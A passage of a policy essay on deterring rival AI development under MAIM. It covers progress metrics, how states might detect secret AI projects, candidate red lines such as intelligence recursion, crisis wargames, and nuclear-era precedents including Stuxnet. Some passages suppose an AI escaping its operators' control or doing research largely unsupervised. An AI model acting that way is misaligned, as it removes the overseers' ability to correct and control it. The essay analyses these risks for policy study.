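where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Nothing in the method requires capability to rise steadily, but at the frontier it rose roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They equate that with time horizons doubling about every five months. At such a rate, the gap between METR's lowest and highest figures for GPT-5.6 Sol amounts to nearly two years of progress.

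The index uses a different scale, and its newer readings also appear to rise steadily. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's o1 scored about 143 in December 2024. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166. The gain was about 23 points in 21 months, or about 13 a year, with no sign of a sudden jump at the end.

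The new kind of reasoning did more than double the pace of improvement, though, since models without it improved by only 6 points a year. A government watching at the time might have taken months to be sure of the change. The two rates differ by 8 points a year, or 2 points after three months, while the 90 percent confidence interval for o1 alone is nearly 3 points wide. A tenfold speed-up in research would be much easier to notice. If it carried over fully to the index, the frontier would rise by more than 11 points a month, almost as much as it now does in a year.

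The index includes only models that someone has tested, and Ho and colleagues left out any with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. A secret project could therefore be advancing at any speed without affecting it. A straight line on the index also does not mean that the consequences arrive smoothly. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that AI is a continuous technology, with no single threshold that confers decisive advantage. The index supports the claim of continuity but cannot settle whether such a threshold exists, because none of the benchmarks measures whether an AI can find submarines. That kind of ability might become useful to a navy quite suddenly, even if test scores had been rising slowly for years.

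### Arnold's objections and the surprise at DeepSeek-R1

Arnold's August 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers argues against relying on MAIM's threat of sabotage, citing four difficulties of this kind. Chips, computing and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but they may be poor proxies for progress, since new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data could matter as much. Progress may come in spurts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow. The work is spread over many organisations, with at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in the United States alone. Watching closely requires espionage, which may itself provoke a crisis, because a spy who can monitor a rival's progress can usually steal it too.

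Arnold's main example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. The company had developed it with considerably less money and much less infrastructure than leading American models required, and credited this partly to better algorithms. The release shook financial markets. Arnold quotes an earlier Cipher Brief article saying that senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, which suggested that American intelligence had not given adequate warning.

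R1 is good evidence that proxies can mislead, since someone who had counted DeepSeek's chips would have expected a less capable model. It is weaker evidence that a rival could develop decisive AI unnoticed, because DeepSeek was catching up with a kind of model that OpenAI had already shown was possible, and it then published the result. Outsiders also can't easily tell what warnings the intelligence agencies had given. Officials may say they were surprised because nobody warned them or because they did not take in the warning.

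The mismatch between computing and results has persisted. The Institute for Progress study, as ServerNews reports it, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing for training as China, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. The opinion article in The Cipher Brief puts the gap at two to three months. The first estimate of the gap is more than twice the second, even though both compare public models that anyone can try.

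Arnold's point about spurts has less support so far, because the index has been so steady. IAPS replies that a large algorithmic breakthrough could catch China unawares, but would be surprising given the trend. It expects even an explosive phase of AI research to last months or years, long enough for a rival to notice. However, the trend covers a period in which people still did most of the research, so it is an uncertain guide to what would happen once AI systems took over.

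### What spies and released models can add

The most direct answer to Arnold is that governments can use spies as well as views of rooftops. A well-placed spy can report what a training run is for and how well it went. IAPS expects China to follow American work closely, because American companies' security is probably too weak to prevent it. Arnold largely agrees about American security, and thinks the United States would find it harder to spy on China, since China's leading firms have close ties to a government with few limits on domestic surveillance. China may therefore have much more of the visibility that MAIM needs than the United States does.

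Even accurate reports from spies can be misinterpreted. IAPS notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that the current kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, Beijing could have excellent reports from inside an American laboratory and still not act on them. Assumptions about Soviet behaviour misled American agencies in much the same way in September 1962. A rival might also plant false reports. Arnold thinks a state would have good reason to understate its progress to avoid sabotage.

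Released models are a more trustworthy source. Leading Chinese firms increasingly publish the weights of their models, so American researchers can test them for as long as they like. Researchers can learn the minimum a firm was capable of on the day of release, but they can't be certain what it has kept back. A government that took over a laboratory for a secret project would presumably stop the releases. A sudden stop might itself be a clue, although companies also stop publishing for commercial reasons.

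The size of the largest projects also makes them easier to observe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) says that rivals can probably see each other's work fairly well as long as frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, though this could change. The point is sound for now, and it rules out some of the more alarming possibilities, such as a small state secretly building the world's most capable AI. It is much less reassuring to a great power watching another great power, which already has dozens of large sites and good commercial reasons for all of them.

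### A project that is trying to hide

A government that wanted secrecy would have several options. It could use buildings without visible cooling equipment. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of chips, though Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power. It could spread the work over smaller sites or put it underground. Simplest of all, it could take over part of a commercial site that everyone has already counted. Against such a project, the sources would be of very unequal use:

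| Source | What it could establish | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and permits | That a large new site exists, roughly how much power it can use and when it opened | A change of use at an old site |
| Chip sales and smuggling estimates | An upper limit on the computing a state could devote to the project | How much it actually devotes |
| Benchmark results | Whether public models have begun to improve faster | Any model that nobody outside has tested |
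| Released weights | The least that the rival can do | Whatever it has held back |
| Spies and intercepted messages | The project's purpose, results and timetable | Possibly the significance of the results, and whether someone planted them |

Only the last of these could reliably distinguish a bid for decisive AI from ordinary business, and it is the hardest to show others. Stevenson could show the Security Council enlarged photographs. A president with a report from an agent inside a Chinese laboratory could not show it without endangering the agent, and sceptical allies would have to take his word for what it meant.

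The most convincing evidence would be the model itself. If spies stole the weights, their government's experts could test the model, but like METR they might not be able to measure its capabilities, and they would have no developer to answer their questions. A government that had the weights would also have much of what it feared the rival would monopolise, so it would have less reason for a confrontation, even if it lacked the chips to run as many copies.

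## Red lines proposed for AI and the objections to them

A president with a secret report from a rival's laboratory would be in a stronger position if he had already said what he would not tolerate, as Kennedy had before he saw the photographs. For AI, the hard part is choosing the red line. The candidates are an amount of computing power, a dangerous capability, an open bid for dominance, and the start of an intelligence recursion.

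*Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series whose authors speak only for themselves, offers a checklist for judging proposed red lines. Its first three conditions are that the rival cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the line, that the other side can monitor the line, and that the other side can explain clearly where the line is. In practice, the crossing should be visible to the other side, be a definite event, look different from ordinary commercial work, and come early enough to leave time to respond. The missiles in Cuba met all four of these tests, though they met the last by only a few days.

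### Computing power

A compute threshold would limit how many operations a developer may use to train a model, or how many chips it may gather in one place. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a moratorium on frontier AI whose members would, as MIRI quotes him, "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The essay itself favours red lines at advanced chip-making or at the concentration of chips in data centres, both of which come long before anyone has a dangerous model.

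Outsiders can watch for concentrations of chips fairly well, but they would struggle to enforce a limit on training, because a site training a model looks the same from above as one answering customers' questions. Huawei's site at Horinger has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. If each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and a training run achieves 40 percent of that, the site performs about 3 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second. It would pass a limit of 10²⁶ operations after 36 days.

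The threshold would also go out of date as software improved, and a limit lowered to keep up would catch many more ordinary projects.

An early line is easier to monitor than a later one, but it is also harder to justify enforcing, so few would believe the threat behind it. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments regard training an AI as normal and legitimate, and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. A president would find it hard to threaten war over a building that has not yet produced anything dangerous.

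### Dangerous capabilities

A red line based on what a model can do would track the danger more closely. According to MIRI, the appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* lists "critical capabilities" that include sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. But Hendrycks and colleagues also wrote in 2025 that some advanced systems without biological safeguards already outscored experts on numerous virology benchmarks. A government that had drawn its line at expert-level virology would have had to decide immediately whether those scores meant the line had been crossed.

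Virology also matters more for terrorism than for the balance between great powers, and terrorism is why Hendrycks and colleagues worry about it. Cyberattack is a better candidate for a red line, but the same ability has a legitimate commercial use, because companies will pay for a model that finds flaws in their software before criminals do. Outsiders know that Anthropic's Mythos can find such flaws largely because Anthropic told them.

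Even a developer may not know when it is about to cross such a line. MIRI notes in its essay that capabilities tend to advance together, so a company that trains a better programmer will probably also get a better AI researcher without aiming for one. Developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. A finished model can also improve considerably with further training, or with software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. A test on the day training ends can therefore miss capabilities the model gains later, and a foreign government would have to judge all this with less information than the developer has.

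### An open bid for dominance

A government could instead respond to what its rival says it is trying to do. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has suggested a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that China would respond if the United States pursued such a plan. An announced national programme would be a visible, definite and early sign of a rival's aims.

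A red line against declared bids for dominance fails the first condition on the checklist, because a state can seek dominance without announcing it. The state could leave the work to private companies or describe the programme as medical research. If rivals punished only declared bids, governments would soon stop declaring them.

These scores are rough judgements, with the missiles of 1962 for comparison:

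| Possible trigger | Visible to a rival | Discrete | Distinct from commercial work | Early enough to act on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missiles in Cuba | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by a few days |
| Compute threshold | Large sites are; their use is not | On paper, but outside estimates are rough | No | Yes |
| Dangerous capability | Mostly when the developer reveals it | No; it depends on the test | No | Depends on the capability |
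| Open bid for dominance | Yes, if it is open | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Intelligence recursion | Disputed; probably only to spies | No; automation rises by degrees | Only when nearly complete | Disputed; estimates run from days to years |

### The case for recursion as the line

The MAIM paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, puts most weight on intelligence recursion, which it defines as "fully autonomous AI research and development" and distinguishes from today's AI-assisted research. In a post on X that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks gave the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. He thought this would probably take months and be "discernible and disruptable through sabotage".

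Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend drawing the line at a recursion, in which AI systems design their own successors, partly because it could suddenly widen a small lead. A state could also lose control of the result because people would supervise very little of the process, and that risk would give even the state's allies reason to be alarmed.

An unsigned reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, written in the voice of MAIM's authors, adds that the threat to a state comes from the gap between it and its rival, whatever level of capability either has reached. If two states acquire the same dangerous capability within months of each other, the balance between them may hardly change. A large gap could open during recursion, so recursion is a better place for a red line than a score on a virology test.

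Critics doubt that rivals would have time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would give rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. They argue that rivals would notice the recursion largely through espionage, since they consider security at most AI laboratories remarkably lax.

### Why critics doubt that anyone could find the line

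Wildeford and Delaney ask where China should draw the line if the United States approaches superintelligence gradually. A state can use salami tactics, automating its research one task at a time, so that no single step is as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. MIRI's essay likewise predicts that AI's help to researchers will increase smoothly.

A smooth increase in automation need not mean a smooth increase in speed. Suppose AI does a share *p* of research work in no time at all, while people do the rest at their usual pace. Research as a whole then speeds up by 1/(1 − *p*), a formula that computer scientists call Amdahl's law:

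| Share of the work automated | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Automating half the work can at most double the speed of research. The tenfold speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues describe requires AI to do nine-tenths of it. Near-complete automation would therefore be a different situation, and a red line there would not be arbitrary. But a rival would have little to react to until automation was nearly complete, and then a great deal all at once. The real speed-up could be smaller, because automated researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run.

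Abecassis also worries that the warning would come late. Once AI systems capable of recursion are in use, it may be a short step from an acceptable use, such as writing software, to building a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. He adds that some people think a recursion could move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja take "too fast" to mean days or weeks.

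Mazarr doubts the line for nearly the opposite reason. He expects many small steps whose benefits may take years to appear, because scientists have to validate discoveries and factories have to make the products. On this view, a rival would never face a moment that justified an attack. In an earlier essay that he quotes, he and two RAND colleagues warned that governments under MAIM would watch each other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He would prefer Washington and Beijing to promise formally not to attack each other's AI programmes. Progress can't be both as slow as Mazarr expects and as fast as Abecassis fears, but leaders would lack a clear trigger in either case, because the danger would build too gradually or the warning would be too short.

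### The replies

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise red line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test that threshold even though it is vague. Laws also work despite using vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja reject "AGI" as a red line because the term has too little meaning to guide anyone. They want governments to start with an ambiguous limit and clarify it through continuing talks.

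The cyberattack comparison is weaker than it looks because governments might not agree that a recursion had happened. When a country's power grid fails, everyone can see it, and the ambiguity is about how much damage would bring a nuclear response. The word "reasonable" works in law because a court can decide afterwards what it meant, but no court could do that for two nuclear powers.

They also argue that if a red line at recursion turns out to be too late, inspections could support earlier ones. MIRI's essay argues that this is circular. A state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage if its rival crosses the line, but it cannot tell whether the rival has crossed until it has the inspections. According to the essay, the only way out is to threaten things unconnected with dangerous AI, and the rival would have good reason to resist such threats as blackmail.

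Inspections may also stop deterring cheating as AGI gets close, when they are needed most. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses a formal model in which two states first decide how closely to oversee their own AI industries, then repeatedly choose whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat. The nearer AGI seems, the less time is left to punish a cheat. Suppose cheating is worth 10 points and the other side can take back 1 point a month until AGI arrives. The threat of punishment deters cheating with two years to go but not with eight months to go, even if inspectors catch the cheat at once. The model also implies that a state that can't monitor its own AI industry can't prove to a rival that it is complying. Governments that want inspections would therefore need to start by registering computing power and auditing facilities at home, while AGI still seems far away.

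Hendrycks and Khoja say that if talks fail, a state can use an early act of sabotage to show a rival that it has crossed a line. This fits badly with the early stages of MAIM, for which Hendrycks and colleagues recommend covert attacks, partly because training runs are unpredictable enough to hide them. Engineers who blame a failed run on bad luck will not realise that a foreign government has sent them a warning.

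The strongest reply from MAIM's defenders is that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is a fair defence of MAIM as a policy, but in making it they accept that leaders might have to act on much poorer evidence than Kennedy had.

### What the laboratories have reported

Two announcements in September 2026 allow a partial test of the dispute. Anthropic said in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People direct the system and still set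 the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

Neither company had crossed the line under MAIM's definition, because neither had made its research fully autonomous. But in the same month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Chinese and American officials could therefore disagree about whether a recursion had begun, with the Chinese quoting Amodei as evidence that it had and the Americans quoting the definition to deny it.

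Whether a company has crossed a red line also depends on what the line measures. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude had written over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. Anthropic would therefore have crossed a line set at AI writing half of its code, but not one set at AI doing half of its research.

If "leading" 26 percent of research meant doing 26 percent of all the work, the maximum speed-up would be about 1.35 times, which is too small to be an emergency. But the share grew by about four percentage points a month between February and August. At that rate, it would rise from 80 to 90 percent in under three months, raising the maximum speed-up from five times to ten. This projection relies on only two measurements, and leading a project is not the same as doing all of it. Still, an intelligence agency that needed three months to confirm a report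 could easily miss the most important part of the change.

Outsiders know the 26 percent figure because Anthropic published it on 17 September. Satellite images would not have shown the rise since February. A rival could have learned of it earlier from a spy or an indiscreet employee, but would then have had to decide whether to trust a rating Anthropic had produced with its own models.

This gives Hendrycks and Khoja some support, since a leading laboratory has published almost exactly the figure a rival would want to track. But Anthropic chose the definition and could stop publishing. A company close to full automation, or a government that had taken it over, would have much more reason to keep the figure secret.

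### Whether any government has announced a line

As of early October 2026, no government appears to have said publicly which advance in a rival's AI would make it act. Reuters reported that on 25 September the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with the next exchange due by November. The talks might eventually produce a shared red line, but the agreement to hold them does not set one. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September, covers internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary and concerns how American companies behave.

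Private warnings may exist. But as recently as August, CNAS (2026), the think tank behind the chip-smuggling estimate, recommended that Washington rehearse when and how it might intervene to halt Chinese work on AGI. It also recommended that the government find a technically sophisticated way to track performance thresholds. This advice suggests that Washington had not yet announced when and how it would intervene.

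The clearest official warning in this area comes from the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, and it would protect an AI project from attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that the review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would have to take that into account before sabotaging an American data centre.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect this to change as officials understand the stakes. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Governments may change their minds, but a red line announced during a crisis would come too late to give a rival fair warning.

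The choice of line could also make a crisis worse. In the RAND podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Karl Mueller warns against treating the competition as a race that one state inevitably wins after crossing some AGI threshold. A government that made AGI its red line would encourage its own officials and its rival's to see the competition that way.

### What players in crisis games react to

Several groups have run games in which people act out an AI crisis. The players risk nothing and learn only what the designers choose to tell them, so the results are a better guide to how people reason than to what a government would do.

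*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, a RAND exercise in which participants advised the president in a discussion chaired by a simulated national security adviser. Participants first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI, and that it wanted government support.

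The players faced something close to a bid for dominance from China and a claimed capability threshold at home, but neither development settled how they should respond. They had to judge whether the technical claims were believable. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to reach it a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response and were more open to options that could destabilise relations with China. Players who worried more about the safety of AI were willing to give up some American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Their advice differed because they disagreed about what AGI would do. Kennedy's advisers also disagreed about how to respond, but they all knew that a nuclear missile could destroy a city.

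Another RAND exercise, Cyber Surprise, ran for six sessions in 2025, according to the newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*. The players, who included former senior national security officials, learned that China had built an AI system called LING MAO that could find and repair flaws in software. American spies then began losing access to Chinese networks as the flaws they relied on disappeared. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American banks, manufacturers and telecommunications companies, and Taiwan suffered disruptions as a typhoon approached.

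The players could see the AI system's effects but lacked reliable intelligence about its capabilities, and they did not know how far comparable American models had progressed. They were also unsure whether the attacks came from the Chinese state, an AI that had escaped its operators' control or someone else. Many still argued for aggressive countermeasures, including sabotaging LING MAO or using what access remained before it vanished. Several described the situation as "use it or lose it". Their willingness to act on such poor evidence is worrying because it suggests that leaders might act without a clear trigger if they think they are about to lose the means to act.

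RAND has since developed a game called Breakwater to study this problem more directly. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) sets out the game's main questions, such as when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, and how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take. RAND presents its findings from early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, so Breakwater cannot yet show that any particular threshold sets off an attack.

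Intelligence Rising is an older game in which teams typically play technology companies and governments, including those of China and the United States. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers report that governments in the game that believe they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". They say this concern has grown over time. Deployment is a later trigger than recursion and probably easier to see, but a rival that waits for it may by then be unable to stop it.

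TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation game in Paris in which a crisis began without any AI breakthrough. An hour into the game, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and the game soon approached a showdown between two nuclear powers. An export ban is public and has a date, so a real crisis over AI might also begin with one, before either government had clear evidence of how close its rival was to decisive AI.

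## How states have responded to rivals arming at home

The missiles in Cuba were unusual because the Soviet Union had deployed them abroad, where the United States could demand their withdrawal. Governments have more often faced rivals arming on their own soil, slowly and partly in secret, as a state building decisive AI probably would. Since the 1950s the United States and Israel have accepted some of these programmes and sabotaged or bombed others. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq to stop a programme that no longer existed.

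### Soviet missiles at home

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. American intelligence had little direct evidence of how many more the Soviets would build. U-2 aircraft had photographed only parts of the country, so analysts based their estimates on what Soviet factories could produce, and Khrushchev encouraged them by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In 1958 the official estimates allowed for as many as 500 ICBMs by the early 1960s. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the "missile gap" supposedly opening in Moscow's favour.

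Satellites showed that the missile gap was imaginary. The first successful mission of the CORONA programme, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all the earlier U-2 flights combined. By September 1961 US intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25, which was probably still too high. Analysts had confused what the Soviets could build with what they had built, and anyone who infers a rival's AI capabilities from its stock of chips could make the same mistake. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, told the public how far ahead the United States was. Some historians think this embarrassment helped persuade Khrushchev to send shorter-range missiles, of which he had many, to Cuba.

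The United States never treated Soviet ICBMs as a reason to attack. A White House aide outlined a surprise attack on Soviet nuclear forces during the Berlin crisis of 1961, but as an option if war over Berlin looked likely, not as a way to stop the Soviets from building missiles. The United States usually responded by building more missiles of its own, and Kennedy kept doing so after he knew there was no missile gap. The Soviets then sped up their own building and overtook the United States in ICBMs around the end of the 1960s. In 1972 the two governments agreed to freeze their launchers, at about 1,600 for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States, and each used its own satellites to check the other.

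The United States tolerated well over a thousand missiles in the Soviet Union after refusing to accept a few dozen in Cuba. Military effect does not fully explain the difference. On 16 October 1962 McNamara told his colleagues that, in his personal view, the missiles in Cuba did not change the strategic balance at all, though the Joint Chiefs thought they changed it substantially. Kennedy was responding to a secret deployment near Florida that he had publicly warned against, and he could threaten Cuba without attacking the Soviet Union itself. None of these conditions applied to missiles in Siberia.

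A rival's data centre at home is much more like a Soviet missile silo than like the missiles in Cuba. But Americans could tolerate Soviet ICBMs because their own submarines and missiles would survive an attack and could retaliate. Decisive AI would, by definition, remove that reassurance, so a government that believed a rival was close to it might be less patient than Washington was in the 1960s.

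### China's bomb and the attack that never came

Kennedy was less willing to accept a Chinese bomb. In January 1963 Bundy told McCone that Cuba and the Chinese nuclear programme were the two issues foremost in the president's mind. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, reconstruct the next two years from declassified documents. A disarmament official remembered Kennedy wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could take out China's nuclear facilities, since "they've only got a couple".

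His analysts had found some of those facilities but misunderstood them. A bomb needs either plutonium, which comes from a reactor, or highly enriched uranium. The other nuclear powers had started with plutonium, so the analysts assumed that China would too. When a U-2 photographed a plant at Baotou that resembled a French plutonium reactor, they took it for one, but it was making uranium compounds. They also underrated the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou. American officials calculated that the building could hold about 1,800 of the compressor stages that enrich uranium, when a weapon required 4,000. The plant nevertheless produced its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium in January 1964.

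In April 1963, the Joint Chiefs gave civilian officials a long list of ways to coerce China, including sabotage, blockade, conventional bombing, a South Korean invasion of North Korea and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. But LeMay, who was usually willing to recommend bombing, called overt military force "unrealistic". Even if pressure led China to sign a nuclear test ban treaty, he wrote, nobody could guarantee that China would keep to it. He thought an attack might work better with Soviet cooperation.

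In July 1963 Kennedy's envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, had instructions to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested, and said that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained. In September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader. He asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou without being shot down, and said he did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed landing in Cuba in 1961. In December the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for a conventional air attack, but it needed so many sorties that they proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

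Meanwhile Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, was studying whether a Chinese bomb would matter as much as Kennedy feared. In October 1963 he concluded that it would not change the balance of military power in Asia. American forces could reach China but China could not reach the United States, so he thought Chinese leaders would probably stay cautious and use the bomb mainly for prestige. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) gives this work much of the credit for avoiding war. That is a little generous, since Burr and Richelson show that Bundy still favoured preventive action, or at least more work on it, in early 1964. They also give considerable weight to Moscow's refusal to help.

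In April 1964 Johnson completed a second study, on the attack itself. He saw some benefits, chiefly that India and perhaps Japan would have less reason to build their own bombs. But American intelligence might not have found all the targets, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Even a successful attack would delay China by only "perhaps four or five years", after which it would probably rebuild underground behind stronger air defences. He considered covert action the most politically feasible option, and thought a team of Taiwanese saboteurs could conceivably destroy Baotou. But the sabotage would have risked war, and Baotou was the wrong target, because it had no reactor and Lanzhou already had its uranium.

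American analysts also misjudged when China would test. In August 1964 satellite photographs showed a tower at Lop Nur, in the western desert, and analysts identified the place as a test site that could be ready within two months. But they thought China was short of plutonium, so they did not expect a test until after the end of the year. On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation to let the test happen rather than attack without provocation, though they kept open the option of bombing the sites if war broke out for another reason. Ten days later Bundy approached the Soviet ambassador once more about joint action and was again unsuccessful. China exploded a uranium bomb on 16 October. The day before, CIA scientists had written that a test could come at any time but would probably come within six to eight months.

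The administration had also considered a public threat. On 4 September William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state and McGeorge Bundy's brother, suggested that Rusk might hint at preventive action in a speech. Robert Johnson objected that a warning would help the Chinese defend their sites and give them an excuse for building the bomb. Instead, on 29 September the State Department told reporters that a test might be near and that China was a long way from being able to deliver a weapon. The announcement was meant to reduce the political importance of a Chinese bomb, whereas Kennedy's warnings in September 1962 had increased that of any missiles in Cuba.

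Johnson's forecast was fairly accurate. China kept a small arsenal for decades, although India tested a nuclear device in 1974. But his reasoning depended on the United States keeping its superiority after China got the bomb. A planner who believed a rival was about to acquire decisive AI could reason the same way and reach the opposite conclusion.

### Osirak and the programme that followed

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Israel had to act before the reactor started up, because bombing it afterwards could spread radioactive material. His deadline was much like the one McNamara had set for an air strike on Cuba, and it did not depend on proof that Iraq was building a bomb.

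Iraq was probably not using the Osirak reactor, which Israel bombed in 1981, to develop nuclear weapons. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and if Iraq had been caught trying, its foreign suppliers would probably have cut off the fuel. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses Iraqi sources to argue that the attack set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. The best argument for the attack is that it also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The new programme was very inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was close to having a nuclear weapon.

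Whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb, and for how long, depends on what Iraq would otherwise have done, which nobody can know. Defenders of the attack can argue that Saddam Hussein would eventually have found a use for the reactor, and that without the strike he might have had a bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. But if he would have left the reactor under inspection, the attack brought an Iraqi bomb closer. Either way, the danger remained until it was removed by the 1991 Gulf War, which began over Kuwait, and the UN inspections that followed.

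Israel destroyed a single large, well-known building, and Iraq responded by working at sites unknown to outsiders. *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, points out that inspectors were surprised by how extensive Iraq's nuclear programme was. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief, warns that a strike can drive work into hiding in this way and leave the attacker with a false sense of security.

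### Iraq in 2003

American analysts had missed so much of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 that they were reluctant to give Iraq the benefit of the doubt again. In October 2002 most of the intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding the programme and could have a bomb within the decade. An important part of their evidence was a shipment of aluminium tubes, which CIA analysts thought were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely to be casings for artillery rockets. Both groups could measure the tubes but disagreed about their purpose, and outsiders might disagree in the same way about the purpose of a data centre.

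In February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, showed satellite pictures to the Security Council, much as Stevenson had shown photographs in 1962. Both sets of pictures were genuine, but Stevenson's showed missiles, while Powell's showed trucks and bunkers whose significance depended on other intelligence, much of it wrong. UN inspectors were back in Iraq, and in March the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, said it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies still invaded on 20 March. The American-led team that searched the country afterwards concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991.

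Iraq contributed to the mistake, because Saddam wanted Iran to believe that he might still have chemical or biological weapons and so had a reason to leave some doubt. A government that exaggerated its progress in AI to impress investors or frighten a neighbour could run a similar risk. The greater worry is that the inspectors' reports made so little difference. A president who is already convinced that a rival is hiding something can take the failure to find it as evidence that it is well hidden.

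### Stuxnet

Security researchers discovered Stuxnet, malicious software, in 2010. It had infected the equipment controlling the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, and made them spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Journalists and researchers generally attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted responsibility. The attackers issued no public ultimatum and did not announce what would trigger an attack, and Iran did not go to war.

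Outside analysts estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. American officials told reporters that the sabotage had set Iran back eighteen months to two years. Sceptics thought the effect was much smaller, because Iran's total output of enriched uranium kept rising in 2010. By 2013 Iran had installed roughly twice as many centrifuges as it had before the sabotage. Stuxnet is the best precedent for the covert sabotage that MAIM relies on. It shows that such an attack can stay secret for a while and need not start a war, but even on the most favourable estimate it delayed Iran by no more than two years.

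Diplomacy later came closer to reversing Iran's nuclear program. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited its enrichment to 3.67 percent, far below the 90 percent suitable for a bomb, and shipped about eleven tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia. IAEA inspectors checked what remained. The shipment is the closest parallel in these cases to the Soviet freighters that carried the missiles home from Cuba in November 1962. But Iran kept its scientists and many of its centrifuges. After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran gradually resumed the work it had given up.

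### The strikes on Iran since June 2025

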